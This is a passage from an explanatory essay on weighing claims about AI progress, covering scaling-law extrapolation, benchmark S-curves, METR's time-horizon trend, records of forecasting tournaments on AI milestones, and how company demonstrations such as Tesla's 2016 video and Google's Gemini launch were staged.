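*Small-Scale Experiments* explains why other researchers have often failed to find such laws in small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. Their results depended mostly on hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law appeared. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Researchers can therefore miss a trend by trying too few combinations.

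They also found that, even with careful tuning, their laws extrapolated well only to models about ten times larger than those used to fit them. Beyond that, fits to different samples of runs disagreed widely, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss L0. When they compared two language model designs, one was forecast to overtake the other if each had its own L0, but not if both had the same L0. Both forecasts used the same measurements, and they disagreed over a range that nobody had tested.

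### From loss to a benchmark score

A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters usually assume it follows an S-curve. They represent a model's ability with one number, x, and calculate the score as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). When x rises from −4 to −3, the score rises from about 2% to 5%. The same increase in x in the middle of the curve, from −0.5 to 0.5, raises the score from 38% to 62%. Near the top, an increase from 3 to 4 adds only about three percentage points.

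Strict marking can make gradual improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the marker accepts only a completely correct answer. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A reader who dismisses a claim because scores have been flat can therefore be as wrong as one who expects a steep rise to continue.

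Researchers call such jumps emergence. Some disappear when graders give partial credit, but others remain under every metric anyone has tried. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often loss can be used to predict scores on downstream tasks, which are the ones a model faces after training, such as answering questions. The paper took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether performance followed a straight line once the loss was transformed with a simple formula. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

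Small changes in the experiment also changed the result. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved along a clean line, while another group's models got better and then worse. Both groups had trained their models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

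The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models much smaller than commercial ones, so it is not a base rate for claims about the best systems. Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, because irregularities partly cancel out. A forecast that general ability will keep rising therefore needs less evidence than a forecast that models will pass a particular exam next spring.

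### From a score to a date

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so many forecasters use dates instead. Compute has grown and methods have improved over time, so a date can stand in for both as long as they keep advancing at their usual pace.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting a model's score. Each started from either the model's training compute or its release date, and predicted the score either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of general ability. One measure was the Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The other, PC-1, is a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks.

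They tested the methods by backtesting, which means using earlier data to predict later data that is already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group, predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Ability measure used on the way | From compute | From release date |
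|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was off by about 8 percentage points. Its usual error is probably a little larger, since luck probably helped it come first among six attempts. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecast on release dates and Elo ratings, because nearly every leading model has a rating. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark from *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project recorded 81% for the end of 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The researchers had worried that their forecast might be too low, because their data mostly predated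 "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, while the same model reached 62% with the best public harness. They therefore made a separate forecast of 54% for simple harnesses. A critic who compared that forecast with the best published score would wrongly conclude that the trend had badly underestimated progress.

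Some of their other forecasts cover such a wide range that they would be hard to get wrong. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, they expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The wide interval accurately reflects how little data they had, and a chart that showed only the central line would hide that uncertainty.

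### METR's time horizon

Trend lines for AI are often short because models master the tests so quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, reports that leading benchmarks often last less than two years. Researchers then move to a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tests on the same scale, the time they take humans.

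As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model several attempts at each task and fits this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

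Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 (an illustrative slope), it is about 1 hour 10 minutes. A speaker can therefore impress or reassure an audience about the same model by choosing which horizon to quote.

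The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

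In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Such a bias matters less for the trend than for any single horizon. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the longest tasks would be more serious because it would change the slope. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

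### Testing the trend on later models

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone can test that trend on models released later. METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. If horizons double every 207 days, or just under seven months, they should have grown 3.2-fold in that time, to about 3.2 hours, but METR (2026) measured 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

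The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, and extending it along the same trend gives 1.7 to 5.6 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. These ranges barely overlap, so the old trend could be right only if METR had greatly underestimated the earlier model and greatly overestimated the later one. That is unlikely, because both models faced many of the same tasks, and an unusual selection of tasks would tend to push both results in the same direction.

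The 12-hour estimate already includes a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained an extra penalty that made the curves too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices would lower the estimate further. Excluding tasks whose text is public reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because this removes a handful of RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR also tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. That lowered the horizon to 9 hours even though it improved the model's record, because a shallow curve was no longer needed to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. None of these adjustments alone brings the estimate close to 3.2 hours, so anyone who relied on the seven-month trend in early 2025 probably expected too little progress.

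By February 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. None took a person more than 30 hours, and in that month's progress report METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next major update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, on which the models did worse. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent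 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This allows a second test. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go. The last column below extends each trend to Astra's release in September 2026. The starting point is the 320 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

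| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Expected by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 49 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2024 came closest. But the starting value is uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value was near the top of that range, the trend since 2023 could also have reached 40 hours, while the trend since 2019 would have reached only 33. The new measurement also comes from different tasks and from a press account that gives only a round figure. It is evidence against the trend since 2019, the slowest of the three, but it doesn't show which of the other two is more accurate.

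### Where extrapolation breaks

A forecast can depend heavily on the start date of the data used to fit the trend. METR's 2025 extrapolation had models reaching a month-long horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time would reach 167 hours in spring 2028, and a 3.6-month doubling time would reach it in spring 2027. A late start date can be justified if something changed at that point, as it plausibly did when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But a forecaster who tries several start dates and shows only one can get almost any slope.

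Changing the tasks can also change the trend, even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better, and it probably is, but some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

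A trend over time also depends on its inputs. If developers stopped increasing compute, the relation between compute and loss could hold perfectly while the line on the calendar flattened. It is often hard to tell which input is driving a trend. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development), reports on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the company's test scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra compute as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites two economists who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If they are right,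 the faster pace will last only as long as the spending keeps growing like that. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning. (Naam's main complaint is that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than those on benchmarks.)

Several curves can fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, and that part alone can't show where the curve will level off. Growth could also speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The METR author points out that in one well-known forecasting model, changing how quickly the doublings speed up moves the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Existing data provide little evidence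 about which value is right. If a forecaster picks the curve after deciding on a date, the forecast only reflects the forecaster's opinion.

### Questions to ask of a chart

A chart supports a forecast if the person showing it can answer questions like these:

1. Does the vertical axis measure what the claim is about, or only something easier to measure?
2. Who chose the start date and the type of curve, and had they already seen how the line would come out?
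3. How wide are the error bars, and would the conclusion survive at both ends of them?
4. Has the same method predicted any results that came in after its author had fixed it?
5. Does the test still contain tasks that the best models fail?
6. Which inputs must keep growing, how fast, and who will pay for them?
7. What measurement, by what date, would show that the trend had ended?

Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* discusses a prediction that people on social media drew from METR's graph in April 2025, after METR had added two new OpenAI models. They predicted that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest mental tasks that take a person over an hour. The graph doesn't support that prediction, because METR had left out almost all messy tasks so that a computer could mark the answers. METR's technical paper warned readers about this. Nobody had defined "a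 reasonable job" either.

The same graph could have supported the narrower claim that by February 2026 the best model would pass about half of METR's own three-hour tasks. That claim would have come true by a wide margin but attracted far less attention.

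## Have trend-based forecasts beaten intuition?

A fair test would compare people's forecasts with those from a fitted trend line, made on the same day for the same questions, and score both once the outcomes were known. Hardly anyone has run such a test on AI progress. However, in several contests people forecast by whatever method they liked, and for some of the questions a reader can calculate what a simple trend line would have predicted.

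### The jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, without multiple-choice answers.

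| Benchmark | Best score in mid-2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025, so the result came three years early. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. AI systems improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool the system.

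The forecasters were a little unlucky. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%. Hypermind's interface also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

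Steinhardt would have forecast less accurately than the crowd. When the forecasts came in, he thought the crowd expected surprisingly fast progress on MATH, and he believed he was already more optimistic than most of his colleagues. Few of those colleagues had recorded a numerical forecast, so nobody can say exactly how wrong they were.

A plain trend line would probably have done even worse than the crowd. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the benchmark came out in early 2021 and 6.9% when the contest opened, so a line through those points is flat. It would have missed the 2022 result by 43 points, compared with 38 for the crowd. On MMLU, the best score was 44% in both September 2020 and mid-2021, so the trend line is also flat. It would have missed by 24 points, compared with 11 for the crowd.

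A trend across model sizes would not have helped much either. Steinhardt and the other researchers who made MATH reported that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". They concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models. That was a sensible reading of the data, and Minerva, which Google had trained further on mathematical text, did use better methods, but nobody could have predicted from the trend when such methods would arrive.

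A forecaster might have come closer by looking at other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. This is only one example, chosen after the surprise, but score histories from many benchmarks would have provided a base rate for sudden jumps and a reason to give a high MATH score more than a negligible chance.

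Trend lines from so few points are also very unstable. On 29 June 2022, the line for MATH was flat. Two days later, a straight line from the 2021 score to Minerva's rose about 2.5 points a month and, if extended, would have reached 100% in early 2024.

### Steinhardt's second attempt

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile. Both were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

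Steinhardt's published reasoning combined trends with a list of specific improvements and an estimate of how many points each might add to the MATH score. Most of those improvements happened. He had forgotten that the next models would be trained on more text as well as being larger, and he had not considered that the next model to set a record might get less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

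This is a good result for a reasoned forecast, but it covers only two numbers for a single year, and both outcomes came from the same model, GPT-4. It also doesn't show how much of Steinhardt's success came from the trend, from his knowledge of the field, or from having just seen the 2022 jump and learned to expect more.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential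 risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts.

On AI, both groups had expected too little. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
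| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally underestimate a whole field. But the superforecasters were further off than the experts every time, and they gave the olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

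This result pools all 38 questions, which range from bioweapons to renewable energy, so it does not show that extrapolation won on AI. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. "No change" would have been a bad guide to fast-moving AI questions. No AI had won olympiad gold by 2022, so the rule would have predicted no gold in 2025 either. "Extend the trend" had little to extend on that question, since AI systems had hardly any history of olympiad results.

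On one AI question in the tournament, participants seem to have ignored a useful trend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their expectations about spending on training with those of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts about 6% to 20%. At Epoch's lowest rate, spending doubles in about two and a half years, compared with more than six and a half at the superforecasters' highest rate.

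Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The question stays open until 2030, but the forecast already looks far too low. This trend was in an input that companies could keep buying more of, so it did not depend on anyone discovering a new method.

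### Do people always underestimate AI?

An earlier Metaculus tournament suggests that the direction of the error depends on what people are forecasting. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that had commissioned the questions, analysed the 69 of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out across all the questions.

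Some of those questions were poor measures of AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months can depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The forecasts also only narrowly beat a uniform distribution over the possible range, and they scored well below the site's average for questions of this type. Even so, raising every forecast because "people always underestimate AI" would have made many of them worse.

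By 2025, the errors on benchmarks had also become less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close on benchmarks related to AI research, and attributed a miss on a cybersecurity benchmark partly to forecasters not extending the trend. One respondent graded her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

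### Evidence from energy

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, though they underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

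The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both climate questions and all four AI questions. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. They may have known more about AI, but a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would produce the same pattern. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

In 2021, Meng and colleagues directly compared experts' forecasts of 2019 energy technology costs with those of statistical models based on past data. The models did better overall, but nearly all the forecasts, including the models', underestimated how far costs would fall. These costs had long records, which the MATH benchmark did not have in 2021, yet the models still missed part of the decline.

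### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks similar questions more often. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. Panellists also disagreed widely, so some individual forecasts can be much closer to the outcome than the median.

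In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which sets a minimum for the actual result.

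The experts underestimated GPT-5.2's score, apparently by five years, but the change in ability was smaller than that error suggests. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those that some model could already solve.

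A later question can be compared more directly with a trend. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the first three rows below. The last three rows extrapolate from 1.5 hours on 20 April, using the doubling times METR published in January. Those doubling times describe the 50% horizon, so applying them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

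| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Trend since 2024 | 11 hours | November 2026 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2026 were close to the slowest of the three trends. Their forecast dates for the eight-hour mark were later than those from all three trends, so the typical panellist must have expected progress to slow down.

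On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The fastest of the three lines reaches that value only in late July. However, the best earlier model came out before 20 April, so lines that start on that date reach each value somewhat too late.

The medians for the end of the year look low. On 8 May, with more than seven months of 2026 left, Mythos was only 18 minutes short of the experts' 3.4 hours. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the best horizon would grow from there to about 7 hours by the end of December.

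Trend-based forecasts have done better than intuition so far, but choosing a trend still takes judgment. The fastest trend gives a horizon three times as long as the slowest by the end of 2026, and someone who chose the slowest would have made almost the same forecast as the panel.

### Trend, inside knowledge and practice

Using a trend, being an insider, and having practised calibration are separate advantages, and a forecaster can have any one without the others, though people discussing these results often conflate them. In the 2022 tournament, the rule that extended the trend used no inside knowledge, and the superforecasters had plenty of practice but mostly did not work in AI.

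Expertise alone has a mixed record in forecasting AI progress. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022. Planned Obsolescence describes the 2016 answers as reasonably well calibrated, though progress was slower than the researchers had expected in games and robotics and faster in language. In mid-2022 the researchers expected that AI would take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

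Some of the insiders' advantage in the 2022 tournament may have come from hearing the news earlier. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time these forecasts were due, and the experts were more likely to have noticed. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts considerably. A generalist could remove much of this disadvantage by checking the latest results before answering.

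Practice at calibration mostly helps forecasters judge how wide a forecast's range should be. In 2022, Steinhardt's median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80.7%, and the median for the tournament's AI experts was 80%. But Steinhardt gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, while the experts gave the same chance to scores above 95%. He attributed his wider range to having practised more, and thought most beginners underestimate how wide the range needs to be.

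Yet the superforecasters, who had practised most, did worst on the four AI outcomes. Practice in other fields may have misled them. People who doubt that anything dramatic will happen do well on most tournament questions, as the success of "no change" suggests, but this habit leads to errors when a field is moving quickly. The habit may not be permanent, since in 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

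### How far ahead the evidence goes

We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the marker "rests on a measured trend" from this evidence, because the contests compare groups of people, most of whom probably used trends to some extent.

The evidence supports a modest preference for claims based on a trend, provided that the trend has several measured points and the claim is about the same quantity. Training costs and time horizons meet both conditions, and people who expected much less than the trend look wrong or are on course to be. In 2021, scores on MATH showed only a flat trend, and a reader who took that as evidence against rapid progress would have wrongly dismissed a claim that came true within a year.

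Nearly all the AI outcomes discussed here arrived within three years of the forecast, many of them within one. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because these allow frequent scoring. They describe extending such methods to questions about the distant future as an open problem.

To test whether short-run accuracy was related to long-run judgment in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

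Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group had moved the other much after four months of discussion. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

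## Was the capability staged, or can others repeat the test?

Most people learn of a new AI capability from a single video, stage show or company announcement, and the company decides what they see. Even if everything in a demonstration is genuine, viewers may learn little about how often the system works or whether it would work for them.

### What a demonstration can hide

Presenters can pick inputs that they know the system handles well, which is why Marcus and Davis ask for a demo that accepts the reader's own examples. Presenters can also repeat a task until it works and leave out the failures. Editors can shorten pauses, join successes from different takes, or cut the hints the system needed. Someone may be steering a robot by remote control, or rewriting a program's instructions between steps. The system shown may also differ from the one customers get, because the company has tuned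 it for the demo or given it far more computing power.

None of this takes a single fake image, so a company can truthfully insist that everything in its video really happened.

Discarded attempts matter more than most viewers would guess. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent take, the chance of at least one success in n takes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that works 20% of the time has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten takes have about an 89% chance of producing at least one good video.

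| Success rate per take | At least one success in 10 takes | At least one success in 50 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a robot works 90% of the time or only 20%. A single attempt announced in advance is useful evidence, because the better robot is 4.5 times as likely to succeed. If the company instead films ten takes and shows the best, the better robot is only about 1.12 times as likely to produce a successful video, so the video hardly helps the viewer decide.

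Cuts make the problem worse. If a robot manages each of three chores 20% of the time, it will do all three in a row in 0.8% of takes, so ten unbroken takes have only an 8% chance of including a complete success. If the company films each chore separately, ten takes of each give it a 71% chance of getting a complete video. A long shot without cuts is therefore better evidence than a montage, though the company may still have filmed it many times.

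### Four demonstrations and what became of them

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving through suburban streets and parking itself. According to the opening text, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, later described how the company made the video, in sworn testimony that Reuters reported in January 2023. Staff had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers had taken over during trial runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park. Elluswamy testified that Tesla wanted to show what it could build rather than what was available to customers in 2016.

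Tesla's filing with California's vehicle regulator suggests how much selection this may have taken. For 2016 the company reported about 550 miles of autonomous driving and 182 disengagements, which are moments when the driver took over or the software stopped driving. That is about one every three miles. If disengagements came at random, a ten-mile drive would have had about a 4% chance of avoiding them, but fifty attempts would have had an 84% chance of producing at least one such drive.

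In November 2022 Tesla opened its city-driving software to every North American customer who had paid for it, but drivers still had to watch the road. Supervised driving like that in the video therefore took about six years to reach ordinary buyers. Tesla took even longer to develop a car that leaves its occupants nothing to do, and its Austin taxis still had an employee on board when they started in 2025.

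In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video. A person draws a duck, plays rock, paper, scissors and arranges pictures of planets, while a voice comments as if it were watching. Bloomberg reported the next day that there had been no live conversation. Google had given the model still images from the footage along with written prompts, and later added a voice reading parts of the prompts. Google's own blog post showed that the prompts helped considerably. For the hand game, the model received all three gestures together, with the hint that it was a game. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but it didn't mention the still images.

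The capability arrived within about twelve months of the staged demonstration. OpenAI demonstrated live conversation about a camera image in May 2024 and gave it to paying ChatGPT users that December, the same month Google opened a live video interface for Gemini to developers. Anyone who bought access to Gemini in December 2023 to build such a product would have been disappointed, though it would also have been a mistake to conclude from the staging that the product was many years off.

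At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported that people had controlled much of this remotely, although the robots could walk on their own. At least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, but Elon Musk had not explained this on stage. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing any significant work in Tesla's factories. Handling objects safely in a crowd is much harder than holding a conversation, which voice assistants could already do in 2024.

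When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that readers could judge the answers themselves. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

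Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). Some of the gain from such testing can be luck. If 27 models were equally good and random error in their ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the highest-rated one would on average be rated about 20 points too high. But the public could already use a model with the ability that Meta advertised, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was available and in first place.

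| Case | What viewers could wrongly infer | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | The car drives itself anywhere | After about 6 years, with a supervising driver |
| Gemini, 2023 | The model watches and talks live | After about 1 year |
| Optimus, 2024 | The robot serves guests on its own | Not by January 2026 |
| Llama 4, 2025 | The download ranks second | Already available from a competitor |

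These four cases can't provide a base rate, because they became famous when journalists or testers exposed them. They do show that staging is better evidence of what a company can do now than of what it will be able to do later. A company that stages a capability probably can't yet offer it reliably, or it would have less reason to stage it. How long it will take to get there depends on the problem. Google needed software that could handle video fast enough, and several companies were close to having it, while Tesla needed cars that almost never make a serious mistake.

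Ordinary advertising leaves out much of the same information without deceiving anyone about a particular event. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) analysed 53 YouTube videos in which companies promoted generative AI products to designers and other creative workers. They identified six patterns of hype with 15 sub-categories. In one sub-category, "black boxing", the company shows an input and a finished result but not the prompts or steps in between. One company labelled its features "magic video", "magic media", "magic animate" and "magic design".

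The study is useful for recognising what a video omits. Zhu and colleagues classified the advertising but did not test the tools, so the study can't show whether videos with more of these patterns advertise worse products. They also chose the creative industries partly because hype is evident there, so their collection can't show how common hype is elsewhere.

### What makes a test repeatable

A repeatable test lets someone with no stake in the result run it again and get roughly the same answer. It needs six things:

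1. The tasks must be new to the model. If the answers were in its training data, it may only be recalling them.
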